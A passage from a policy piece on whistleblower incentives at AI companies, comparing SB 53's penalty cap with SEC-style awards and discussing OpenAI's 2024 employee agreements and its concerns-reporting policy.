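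An award on the SEC's model would add little to SB 53, because the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an employee thinks that reporting carries a 50% chance of losing a job worth $1 million to her, including shares she doesn't yet own, and a 10% chance of leading to the maximum penalty. Her expected loss is $500,000, while her expected award, at 30% of the penalty, is $30,000. A protection that restored half of her expected loss would be worth $250,000. For an award alone to cover that loss, the penalty would have to be nearly $17 million.

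AI employees can already win an SEC award if the problem they report is also a securities violation, for example if a company misleads investors about the safety of its models. Some may have waived their right to an award. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to do this. OpenAI had already dropped exit terms that let it cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it.

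OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In it, the company promises not to retaliate and gives staff a hotline, but doesn't reward them for using it. No AI company appears to have published an internal scheme that gives staff money or awards for safety reports. A developer that wanted to try one could start by telling staff what had changed because of their reports, as the children's hospital did.
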